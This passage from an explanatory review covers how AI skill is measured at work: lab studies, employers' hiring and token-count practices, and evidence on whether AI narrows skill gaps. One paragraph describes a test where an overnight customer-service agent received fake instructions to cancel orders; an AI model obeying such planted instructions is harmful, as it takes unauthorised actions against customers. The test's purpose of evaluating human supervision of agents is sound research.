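Among the 76 workers who completed the surveys, those more familiar with large language models had higher skill ratings. The rank correlation was modest (0.297), but chance would produce one as strong only about 1% of the time. Attitudes largely didn't predict skill, except for comfort with delegating important tasks to an agent (0.238). These results don't show whether using the tools builds skill or people who are good with them use them more.

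A language model checked the record of each session for 11 habits, such as asking for changes or giving the agent an example of good work. Work scored 84.7 on average when the worker had told the agent who the audience was and 68.1 otherwise. The number of messages made no difference. Six of the habits clearly went with higher scores, but checking facts, which most definitions of AI literacy stress, was not one of them. The AI judges may have missed the mistakes that checking prevents, or workers may have checked most when something already looked wrong.

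### Job skill or skill with AI?

CollabSkill's design doesn't separate skill at the job from skill with AI, because nobody did a task without an agent. Giving accountants accounting tasks makes the comparison fairer, but some accountants are better than others. An excellent accountant who writes vague prompts could get the same rating as a mediocre one who writes superb prompts. The rating also reflects care and effort, and the bonuses for the top three workers may have motivated some people more than others. To separate job skill from AI skill, researchers need to see the same people work without AI as well. Riedl and Weidmann do this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which separates solo ability from collaborative ability.

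Three of the agents also did well without workers, averaging between 77 and 79 points out of 100, while sessions with a worker averaged 78.6. If a worker can score about 78 by pasting the task into an agent, the most skilled worker can do at most 22 points better. The agents running alone had instructions from AI researchers, so an ordinary worker who pasted in the task might score somewhat less, but would still score high.

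The best quarter of workers beat an agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the worst quarter did so in 27%. This gap may overstate how much skill matters, because the researchers sorted the workers using scores from those same sessions. Lucky sessions would have put some people in the top quarter and also helped them beat the agent. The evidence would be more convincing if ratings from a worker's early sessions predicted the results of later ones. Shao and colleagues warn against using the ratings to screen individual workers.

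Peh and colleagues instead try to keep job knowledge out of the test by putting every fact a candidate needs into the materials. But the AI reads the materials too, so the more facts a test supplies to be fair to people from other professions, the more it helps candidates who copy the AI's answers. If it leaves facts out, it favours people who know the job.

### Nobody has validated a test of supervising agents

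Verí found no validated test of individuals, among the publications in the review, that covers all the skills needed to supervise AI agents, from limiting an agent's permissions to checking whether it did what it reported. Some tests cover some of these skills. The questions for Navy trainees, for example, cover some supervision, but only for one occupation. Commercial coding tests now let candidates use AI, but Peh and colleagues found no published validation of any of them.

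*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to what such a test would need. Thirty-six people who knew some Python had a coding agent write six short programs. In two of the six, the researchers had planted a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

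Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with a recorded result. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed a mistake as when they had fixed it, so asking people how sure they are would not reveal who supervises well. Time spent was a better guide, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on programs where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 on those where they did not.

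Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. CollabSkill found that familiarity with language models went with better results, but it scored the finished work as a whole. This experiment measured whether people caught a particular fault, and for that, knowing the subject appears to matter more than knowing the tool.

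The experiment was not designed to grade individuals, and its results show how hard that would be. Each participant had only two hidden mistakes to find, and participants fixed 75% of the mistakes in one program but 8% in another, so a person's result depended heavily on which programs they got. People also fixed hidden mistakes more often right after a program that had visibly failed (12 of 24 cases) than when a correct program came between the two (1 of 11). Those 11 cases come from only six people, but if the pattern holds, a test full of faults would keep candidates more alert than they are in an ordinary week, when most of the agent's work is fine.

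Examiners could wait for the agent to make its own mistakes instead of planting them. Peh and colleagues tried this with an agent that handled customers' messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. They gave it careful instructions in some runs and a single line in others. It made no refunds or wrong cancellations in any run, so the test couldn't tell careful supervisors from careless ones.

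Reviewing finished work is also only one of the ways developers oversaw agents in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026). Verí suggests scenarios that would test other parts of the job, such as noticing that a new fact has made the approved plan out of date or deciding how to recover from an agent's mistake. Researchers would then have to follow candidates at work for a month or two to see whether those with higher scores let through fewer unauthorised actions and unsupported claims.

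## How do employers judge AI skill in hiring and appraisal?

Employers already judge people's AI skill without a validated test. Some watch candidates use AI or ask managers or colleagues how well a person uses it, while others count log-ins or tokens used, or rely on certificates. In a survey of British business leaders, 63% said their organisations consider AI skills in promotions, 61% in performance reviews and 31% in setting pay, according to The Global Recruiter's *Businesses race to make AI a workplace requirement* (2026). HiBob, which sells personnel software, ran the survey and asked only people who hire for AI skills, so the figures for all employers are probably lower.

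### Interviews in which candidates may use AI

In January 2026, McKinsey's careers page told applicants not to use AI during assessments (Fortune, 2026), but the firm was already trying out an interview that asked them to use it. Graduate candidates used Lilli, the firm's in-house AI assistant, to analyse a case study and refine their conclusion (The Irish Times, *McKinsey challenges graduates to use AI chatbot in recruitment overhaul*, 2026).

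By July the pilot had become a regular interview at some offices, mostly in Europe. Simone Jacobi, McKinsey's director of talent assessment, described it for *McKinsey AI Interview (Lilli)*, a guide from Management Consulted, which sells interview coaching. Candidates start a client problem without AI, get the free version of ChatGPT partway through, and finish without it. This interview counts as much as any other. Jacobi said McKinsey can teach prompt writing on the job and wants to see "how well you question what it gives you".

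The interviewer therefore observes a person's reasoning as well as the answer. The final part, done without AI, also limits the AI floor, because a candidate who has only repeated ChatGPT's ideas has to defend a recommendation alone. But candidates can rehearse scepticism. Management Consulted advises them to explain aloud why they kept or dropped each answer, and someone could learn to say "I'd want to check that figure" about every figure without knowing which one is wrong. ChatGPT may also make a serious mistake in one interview and none in the next, so some candidates never get an error to catch. A person who is excellent at case studies may also do well after little practice with AI.

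Bain, a rival consultancy, leaves candidates alone for 40 minutes with ChatGPT, Excel, PowerPoint and a client's files, according to people who have taken its interview since autumn 2026. Candidates then present for 10 minutes and answer questions for 30. The interviewers see the finished work and whether the candidate understands it, but they don't see how the candidate used the AI. Bain hasn't said how much weight the interview carries.

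In 2025, Meta began testing coding interviews with an AI assistant, first using its own staff as mock candidates. A spokesperson said the company wants engineers to use AI in their daily work, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to let candidates use AI during coding interviews* (2025). In October, Meta began piloting a 60-minute version with real candidates, in place of one of two coding rounds.

To validate such an interview, an employer could compare candidates' results with the quality of their later work. McKinsey's early pilot did not affect hiring, so the firm could have checked whether the hires who had done best with Lilli later did better work with AI. Management Consulted doesn't report whether it did, and Peh and colleagues found no such check for commercial coding tests.

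### Asking candidates what they have done with AI

Zapier, which makes software for automating office tasks, has assessed every candidate's "AI fluency" since 2025. It does so in the application, a first screening by a person or an AI, a skills test and an interview with an executive (St.Dic, 2026, *One year later*). The assessment has four levels, from "unacceptable" to "transformative".

In March 2026 Zapier raised the minimum AI skill it expects of job candidates. Previously, they had to show that they had used AI with a purpose and could describe the effect. Now they must use AI in their main work, in a way they can repeat and with a clear benefit. A salesperson who uses AI to draft emails and summarise calls falls short, while one who has built a research routine to run before every client meeting, and can demonstrate it live, meets much of the requirement.

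Much of this evidence is the candidate's own account. Metaview, a vendor that writes about interviewing, points out that the interviewer never sees the work itself. A candidate could describe a colleague's system as their own, or credit AI with an improvement that came from a new price list. A live demonstration is harder to fake, and a candidate who borrows a story has to keep it consistent through several rounds of interviews.

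The levels also reward enthusiasm. In the first version, Zapier put people who were "skeptical of value" in the bottom level, so a candidate could gain by sounding keen. The 2026 version is more careful, at least for personnel staff. Zapier now objects to scepticism that they haven't tested, which leaves room for someone who tried AI on a task and had good reason to stop.

According to St.Dic, all of Zapier's staff now use AI, but that doesn't show that candidates with higher scores do better work. Zapier would find this hard to establish from its own records, because it doesn't hire people below the minimum and so can't see how they would have done.

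### Reviews and promotions

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. In the memo, which Willison (2025) quotes, he suspected that many people give up when their first prompt doesn't work, and thought feedback from colleagues would help. Colleagues see things a manager misses, such as a draft full of invented figures, but they also notice who talks about AI most and may mistake confidence for skill.

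The cybersecurity company Mimecast says it gives employees no credit for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). Its managers are supposed to judge the value employees create and how they rethink their work, and bonuses depend partly on company-wide results. About half the staff have also set themselves AI goals, such as learning to build a team of AI agents. But custom AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use, and people who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" tend to get lower ratings. Managers who can't tell how much value someone added could therefore judge them by their usage instead.

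Meta has changed its policy the most. In November 2025 it told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation (HR Grapevine, 2025). By early 2026 token use was one of hundreds of measures in its performance system, according to a Chinese financial news site (龙, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*). In September 2026 two executives told engineers that Meta "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" and that managers should look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said labels such as "AI Native" had never counted in reviews, but that some employees disagree.

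According to the same memo, AI agents help with 93% of Meta's code changes. When almost everyone uses the tools, the company can't distinguish engineers by whether they use them. Under the new guidance, an excellent engineer with mediocre AI skills can get a top rating. That makes sense if the company wants good software and doesn't mind how people produce it.

### Counting log-ins and tokens

In February 2026 the consultancy Accenture told its associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. It had begun recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). A log-in shows only that someone opened the tool, so a manager could log in every week without using it for any work.

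Token counts contain more information, but people can inflate them just as easily. A Meta employee built a leaderboard of the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 colleagues. The person in first place used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, a figure that the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 repeats in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). That averages over 100,000 tokens a second, far more than anyone could read. Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, had encouraged engineers to spend on AI without limit but did not make the list. The employee took the leaderboard down in April, after its data leaked.

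Using AI to raise one's usage count is called "tokenmaxxing". Some Amazon employees said colleagues were having AI agents do unnecessary tasks to use more tokens, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce doing the same to reach usage targets.

Employers pay for those tokens. The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) describes some technology workers trying to use fewer by June 2026, and Microsoft has since limited what its engineers can spend, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. An engineer whose heavy use looked like skill in March could look wasteful a few months later with no change in skill.

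### Five prompts or fifty

Suppose two analysts finish the same sales report on the same day, one with 5 prompts and the other with 50, each in a single conversation with an AI assistant. Each prompt and its reply add 500 tokens, and the assistant processes the whole conversation again every time. After n prompts, the total is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 250n(n + 1)

That comes to 7,500 tokens for the first analyst and 637,500 for the second.

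| Measure | First analyst | Second analyst | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days logged in | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Prompts | 5 | 50 | Second, by 10 times |
| Tokens used | 7,500 | 637,500 | Second, by 85 times |
| Tokens per finished report (fewer is better) | 7,500 | 637,500 | First, by 85 times |

The analysts' ranking depends on the measure, and no row measures the quality of the report. The first analyst may have supplied the right spreadsheet, explained who would read the report and corrected the draft by hand, or sent off the first draft unread. The second may have questioned every claim, or started with a vague request and spent 45 prompts repairing the result. Some of the best checking uses no tokens, such as opening last year's accounts to see whether sales rose.

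An efficiency measure like the one in Mimecast's reports to managers is flawed because the most efficient way to finish a report is to accept whatever the AI writes first. In Shao and colleagues' study, the number of messages made no difference to the quality of the work. To compare two analysts, a manager would have to read both their reports and check some of the figures.

### Why employers use rough measures

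Reviewing employees' work takes time and doesn't show how much of its quality came from AI. 虎嗅网 argues that companies count tokens instead because usage is easy to measure and the value of AI is hard to measure. Some companies also care more about changing habits than measuring skill. Accenture's policy came as consultancies were pushing reluctant staff to adopt AI. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes the assumption that people who use AI more will become skilled and comfortable with it sooner, and that some will find uses the company hadn't thought of.

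Token counts can help employers judge AI skill when few workers have tried the tools, because someone who has never opened the company's assistant is unlikely to be good at using it. The difference between a thousand tokens and a million is much weaker evidence of skill, and rewarding higher counts encourages people to produce tokens instead of better work. A company could use token counts to decide whom to offer help and exclude the counts from promotion decisions.

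### Certificates and badges

Mimecast's employees can make an AI fluency certificate one of their yearly goals. Those who earn higher certificates get a larger token allowance, and the company raffled AirPods to encourage early sign-ups for training. The Decoder reports that Accenture says it has trained more than 550,000 of its nearly 800,000 staff in generative AI. Accenture also started counting senior staff's log-ins, so it evidently didn't take training as proof that they used the tools.

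A certificate for finishing a course shows attendance, and one that requires a supervised quiz may also show knowledge. Neither shows how well someone handles a real task unless the provider also marks work done under supervision. The weak results for company certificates in Stephany and colleagues' experiment suggest that recruiters have doubts about them too.

### Workers who had less chance to use AI

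The most serious objection is that these measures disadvantage people who take leave. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company, saying it had used token dashboards, activity monitoring and other scores to choose whom to lay off. All 26 had taken protected leave, many of them for pregnancy or a new child. They argue that nobody can build up such scores while on medical or family leave, so the method harms women more (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). Meta says the claims have no merit and that people made the decisions, not AI. A judge refused to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*).

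Whatever the court decides, someone who uses AI at the same rate as a colleague while working, but spends 13 weeks of a 26-week review period on leave, will have half the colleague's total. Dividing each total by the weeks worked corrects for this, provided that whoever compiles the figures knows about the leave.

Access also varies among workers. Accenture exempts staff in 12 European countries and those on US federal contracts, so some candidates for the same promotion will have a log-in record and others won't. Some employees there call the tools "broken slop generators". A low count may be a sign of good judgement if the person tried a bad tool and went back to a better method. In China, some technology companies don't provide AI tools, and 虎嗅网 describes workers paying for their own subscriptions, which can cost 2,000 yuan a month. In Germany, works councils, the elected bodies that represent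 staff, have a legal say over technology that monitors performance, and Cornelißen calls token counters a delicate matter there.

Hiring raises the same problem. Zapier offers every applicant training materials, but its higher skill levels require work that a person has improved with AI over several months. An applicant whose last employer banned AI can study the materials for a week and still have no such work to show. Mimecast gives certified staff larger allowances, so people who already had time to study can also practise more than their colleagues.

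## Do AI tools narrow the gaps between workers?

Most studies that compare workers with and without an AI tool have found that weaker workers gained more from it, but in a few settings, including small businesses in Kenya, stronger workers gained more.

### The first studies, from 2020 to 2023

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the earliest well-known study, followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by online chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, their employer gave many of them a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. Managers decided who got it first, so the estimate comes from comparing how agents' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed over the same period for agents who didn't yet have it. A randomised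 pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

The developer had trained the tool on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. Beginners therefore got suggestions based on what the best agents did, while the best agents got suggestions that resembled what they already did. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Less skilled agents gained more than others with the same experience, and newer agents gained more than others with the same skill.

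*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment from early 2023 in which 453 college-educated professionals did two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a random half got ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. On the second task, they took 40% less time than the group without it, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored their work 0.45 SD higher. Among people without ChatGPT, grades on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT the correlation was only 0.14, so a person's first grade was almost no help in predicting their second.

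Noy and Zhang's explanation is that people added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of those with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and most of the others changed little. The work of those who used it scored no higher on average than ChatGPT's raw output, which would be the AI floor in a work test, so little of the writers' own skill showed in the result.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom got training in prompting. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and their work was more than 40% higher in quality. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, using AI could make their work worse.

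*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer with 4,867 software developers in 2022 and 2023. The companies randomly chose which developers got early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%). Cui and colleagues call their evidence about junior staff suggestive, and only Microsoft supplied hiring dates and job levels. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

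| Study | Who counts as weaker | Gain for weaker workers | Gain for stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Bottom fifth on speed, resolved issues and customer ratings | 36% more issues resolved per hour | No clear change for the top fifth, and slightly lower quality |
| Noy and Zhang | People with a low grade on the first task | 1 to 2 points on a 7-point scale, and about 10 minutes saved | Same grade, and about 10 minutes saved |
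| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Lower half at the start | About 43% | About 17% |
| Cui and colleagues | Recent hires and junior staff | Larger increase in completed tasks | Smaller increase |

The consultants' percentage gains are measured from different starting scores. The lower half probably gained more points too, because the top half could have matched it only by starting with scores about 2.5 times as high (0.43 / 0.17), which is unlikely within one selective firm.

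In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the gap between writers narrowed in quality but hardly at all in speed, because good and bad writers saved about the same amount of time. An employer who cares mainly about turnaround would have seen everyone speed up but the slower writers stay slower.

### People with more and less education

The people in each of these studies had similar jobs, and their employers had already chosen them, often for their education. The results therefore provide little evidence about the gap between people who went to university and people who didn't. Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment to measure that gap.

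The participants were adults aged 25 to 45, recruited in Argentina between September and November 2025. The 520 in the less educated group had finished secondary school and at most half of a further qualification, while the 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Participants answered an imaginary boss's email about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop, using an attached report with text, a chart and a table. They answered three questions to diagnose the problem, then proposed a solution. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

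Cruces and colleagues gave 562 randomly chosen participants an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a chat window beside the task, after a short tutorial on how to use it. Content counted for two thirds of the mark and writing for one third. An AI model marked every reply ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. Two economics students who didn't know which participants had the assistant marked a tenth of the replies by hand, and their marks correlated above 0.9 with the AI's.

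The scores below are in SD, with the average for less educated participants without AI set at zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Gain from AI | 1.242 | 0.834 | −0.408 |
| With AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |

Both groups gained a great deal, but the less educated gained 0.408 SD more, or 74% to 75% of the original gap. Cruces and colleagues therefore say that AI closed three quarters of it. The last row shows the remaining gap as 0.140 SD, calculated from the rounded figures. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD, so AI may have closed the gap completely or left more than half of it.

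AI improved participants' diagnosis of the problem as well as their prose. Among less educated participants, 50% identified the real cause without AI and 84% did with it. Among more educated participants, the shares were 65% and 88%. Speed again followed a different pattern. Less educated participants saved about 1.0 minute and more educated ones about 1.5, on a task that took about ten and a half minutes without AI, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

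Among participants who had AI, about 21% of the more educated scored close to the maximum mark, compared with 13% of the less educated. Most people scored well below the maximum, so the cap on marks can't explain the whole result, but a harder task might have given the more educated more room to pull ahead.

### How each group used the assistant

Cruces and colleagues had an AI model classify the conversations of the 471 participants who used the assistant during the task. Both groups relied on it about equally. Participants sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. About two thirds told the assistant to draft the reply.

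The differences between more and less educated participants were in how they prompted the assistant and how they used its answers. More educated participants gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, scoring 0.174 standard deviations higher on an index of such instructions. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely to begin with a highly specific prompt and 7.5 points more likely to work in an organised sequence. Of all users, 64% pasted the assistant's text whole into their reply, and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated participants more often paraphrased the text or combined it with their own writing.

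These habits resemble the directing and checking that most definitions of AI literacy include, and they may explain why a small gap remained, but the evidence is weak. Together, the measures of AI use account for 49% of the variation in users' scores, but they include how much help people asked for, which hardly differed between the groups. People who understand a problem also find it easier to write a specific prompt about it, so specific prompts may be a sign of understanding rather than the cause of higher scores.

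### What remained without the assistant

Immediately after the task, everyone explained the cause of the problem to the boss, who hadn't read their email yet, and answered two multiple-choice questions about the task, all without AI. The more educated scored 0.300 SD higher than the less educated among people who had done the task without AI, and 0.200 SD higher among those who had used AI.

Access to the assistant raised less educated participants' later scores by 0.171 SD, much less than the 1.242 SD they had gained on the task itself. More educated participants gained 0.071 SD, which may be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' later gains may also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI narrowed the gap in what people could do afterwards.

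Cruces and colleagues also divided the people with AI by how much help they had requested and how long they had spent on the task, splitting each at the median:

| Help from AI | Time on the task | Score on the task | Score afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| More | Less | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Less | More | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who got a lot of help did equally well on the task whether they spent more time on it or less, but only those who spent more time could explain it well afterwards. A manager comparing their replies could not have told which writers would be able to answer questions about them. People chose how long to spend, so the more patient or interested ones may have done better anyway, although the pattern held after Cruces and colleagues adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience.

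The follow-up covered the same problem a few minutes later, so it could test whether people had taken in an answer but not whether they lose skills in the long run. The evidence on support agents covers several months. When the tool broke down, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The benefit grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but the agents seem to have learned some of what the tool suggested.

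### How far a 20-minute experiment applies

Participants spent about 21 minutes on the experiment, including about ten on the task. The report contained everything they needed, and the researchers had already loaded it into the assistant. A real analyst has to work out which files matter, find them and give them to the AI. People with less AI literacy might have failed at those steps, which the experiment left out. Participants also didn't have to persuade a colleague or live with the consequences of a bad recommendation.

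About 13% of participants who weren't supposed to have AI probably used it anyway, which makes the measured benefit smaller than the true one. More than a third of eligible people didn't finish, but the dropout rate was similar with and without AI. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models.

Equal access was part of the design, and workplaces don't guarantee it. Cruces and colleagues point out that more educated workers already use AI more. Their own figures show how much that could matter. If every more educated participant had the assistant and none of the less educated did, the gap would be 1.382 SD, two and a half times the gap without AI. If a share q of the less educated had it, their average would be 1.242q, and the gap would be

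1.382 − 1.242q

This equals the original 0.548 when q is about 0.67. So when all the more educated have the tool, AI narrows the gap on this task only if more than about two thirds of the less educated have it too.

A narrower gap in performance may not reduce the gap in pay. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger starts from the results of these experiments and asks whether they mean less inequality. Employers might pay beginners more because they produce more. They might also stop paying extra for experience, because beginners can now do work that used to take years of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, and Cruces and colleagues measured performance on one task.

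### Where stronger people gained more

Otis and colleagues gave a business assistant powered by GPT-4 to half of a group of more than 600 entrepreneurs in Kenya. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on average. But businesses that had been doing well appeared to improve, while those that had been doing badly did worse. Palmer's *Do highly educated people get more out of AI?* quotes estimates of a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for the stronger ones.

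Suppose one shop earns 100 a week and another earns 200. With those effects, they would earn 90 and 230, and the stronger shop's lead would grow from 100 to 140. Their average would rise from 150 to 160, which a researcher could easily fail to distinguish from no effect. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide losses for the people the tool was supposed to help most.

Cruces and colleagues summarise two other studies with similar results. In a university debating competition, Roldan (2024) found that AI raised performance more among higher-ability participants. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) analysed data from more than 160,000 software developers and found that experienced developers accounted for most of the gains, with little sign of any benefit for people early in their careers.

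That last result conflicts with what Cui and colleagues found. Their design was stronger because chance decided who got Copilot, whereas Daniotti and colleagues observed developers who had chosen whether to use AI. Experienced developers may adopt it for the projects where it helps most, which would inflate their estimated gain. But Cui and colleagues tested an early autocomplete tool inside three large companies, and juniors may gain less from other coding tools elsewhere. Since both studies covered developers, occupation alone doesn't determine who benefits.

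### Why the results differ

Short experiments tend to use tasks on which AI narrows gaps. Researchers need work that they can explain to strangers, that takes less than half an hour and that graders can mark cheaply. Noy and Zhang considered testing factual accuracy, but expected that it would make the tasks artificial or the fact-checking too expensive. They used self-contained writing tasks that a participant could describe in one prompt, which AI does well with little help. A Kenyan shopkeeper, by contrast, has to decide which problem to raise with an AI assistant, explain the business from scratch, and then act on the answer. Noy and Zhang suspected that people's skills would complement AI more strongly in real, open-ended work.

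A ceiling on what the AI can contribute also narrows gaps. In the simplest case a worker submits whichever is better, their own work or the AI's:

result = max(s, a)

Here s is the quality of the worker's own work and a is the quality of the AI's. If two workers produce work worth 4 and 7 and the AI's is worth 6, they end up with 6 and 7, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 1. The stronger worker gains nothing because their own work is already better than the AI's. This roughly describes the grades in Noy and Zhang's experiment and the support agents' speed. It doesn't explain why the best agents' quality fell slightly, since choosing the better of two replies can't make anyone worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted top agents or that they accepted adequate suggestions to save effort. Top agents' use of the tool's suggestions rose over time as quickly as everyone else's.

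Profits have no maximum, and no assistant can run the shop. What matters more there is whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an assistant gives ten pieces of advice, each good one adds £10 to a shop's weekly profit, and each bad one takes £10 away. One owner follows all of it, and another recognises the bad advice and ignores it:

| Good pieces of advice out of ten | Owner who follows everything | Owner who ignores the bad advice |
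|---|---|---|
| 10 | £100 | £100 |
| 8 | £60 | £80 |
| 4 | −£20 | £40 |

Being able to judge advice makes no difference when all of it is good, but when most of it is bad, the same assistant makes the owner who can judge it richer and the other poorer. Support agents also had to choose which suggestions to follow, and on average they followed only 38%. But following the tool closely was a good strategy, because the firm had trained it on its best agents' replies to the same kind of customer and it made no suggestions when it had too little data on a topic. Agents who followed it most in their first month gained about 25%, and those who followed it least gained about 10%.

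Whether AI narrows the gaps also depends on whether the people who write well are the ones who judge well. If the same people do both well, they stay ahead when AI takes over the drafting; otherwise, someone who judges well can overtake others despite writing badly. Benzell and Myers (2026), whose model Cruces and colleagues cite, attribute the mixed findings to how workers' skills are correlated across tasks and to what the technology can do.

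### Which explanations have evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap seemed to narrow only because agents who had a bad month just before getting the tool would have recovered anyway. They found no sign of this pattern, in which strong agents' results fall back while weak agents' results rise. They also found that less skilled agents began to write more like the best ones, as one would expect if the tool spread the best agents' methods.

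There is less evidence that open-ended work rewards people who choose advice well. Anand and Idan come closest to testing this. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted which of their students gained from ChatGPT, but students with little skill at using it gained little or even did worse. That skill may reflect other traits. However, when Anand and Idan gave some students a roadmap of the topics, results varied less, which suggests that more structure can replace some of the judgement that open-ended work demands. Their study was small and concerned learning, not running a business.

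Dell'Acqua and colleagues varied whether a task was within the model's abilities, not whether it was self-contained. A direct test would give people the same problem and the same AI, but randomly vary how much of the work of defining the problem was already done. The Argentine email task could be adapted for this. Some participants would receive the question and the report as before, while others would get a vague complaint from the boss and a folder of mostly irrelevant files. If the education gap stayed small for those given the report but widened again for those given the folder, the form of the task would explain at least part of the difference between the Argentine and Kenyan results.

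## Is skill with AI a separate ability, and does it decide who gains?

AI literacy matters as a separate skill only if some people do much better or worse with AI than their ability at the job would predict. Otherwise, an employer hiring analysts could pick the best analysts and ignore AI literacy. Researchers can test this by observing the same people with and without AI, as Riedl and Weidmann did in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, or by measuring skill with AI beforehand and checking whether it predicts who gains, as Anand and Idan tried to do.

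### Two abilities for each person

The first approach uses data from an earlier experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which paid Americans on the survey platform Prolific to answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine others with a chatbot. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and whether people could consult it at once or had to commit to their own answer first. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer.

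Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 questions. People working alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o raised their chance of answering correctly by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, after adjusting for question difficulty. The 2025 version of *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* put the gains at 29 and 23 points, so the estimates depend somewhat on the analysis.

To separate the two abilities, they modelled the log-odds of a right answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance of getting it right. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%. For person i and question j:

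alone: log-odds = θᵢ − βⱼ

with AI: log-odds = κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Here θ is solo ability, κ is collaborative ability, β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when people have AI. Both conditions used the same questions, which keeps people who happened to get harder ones from appearing less able.

Three solo questions are far too few to measure one person's ability well. The typical uncertainty about an individual's solo ability (0.91) is larger than the SD of solo ability across the whole group (0.85), so Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. But their model can still estimate how much abilities vary in the group and how strongly solo ability and ability with AI are correlated. Similarly, you can't learn one person's weight from a bathroom scale with large random errors, but if 667 people each step on it twice, you can estimate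 how much their weights differ.

The model with two abilities was better at predicting answers left out of the fitting than a simpler model that gives each person a single ability, by a margin five times the standard error. Solo and collaborative ability had a correlation of 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), so people who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but with many exceptions.

The correlation may really be higher. Some participants answered a second set of questions alone, which gives a better measure of their solo ability. Among them, the correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.64. The formula for two bell-curve scores, which the section on questionnaires used for self-ratings and tests, turns these correlations into chances:

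| Abilities compared | Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half on one is in the top half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Solo and collaborative, all participants | 0.34 | 61% |
| Solo and collaborative, people with more solo answers | 0.64 | 72% |
| Solo ability in two separate rounds | 0.82 | 81% |

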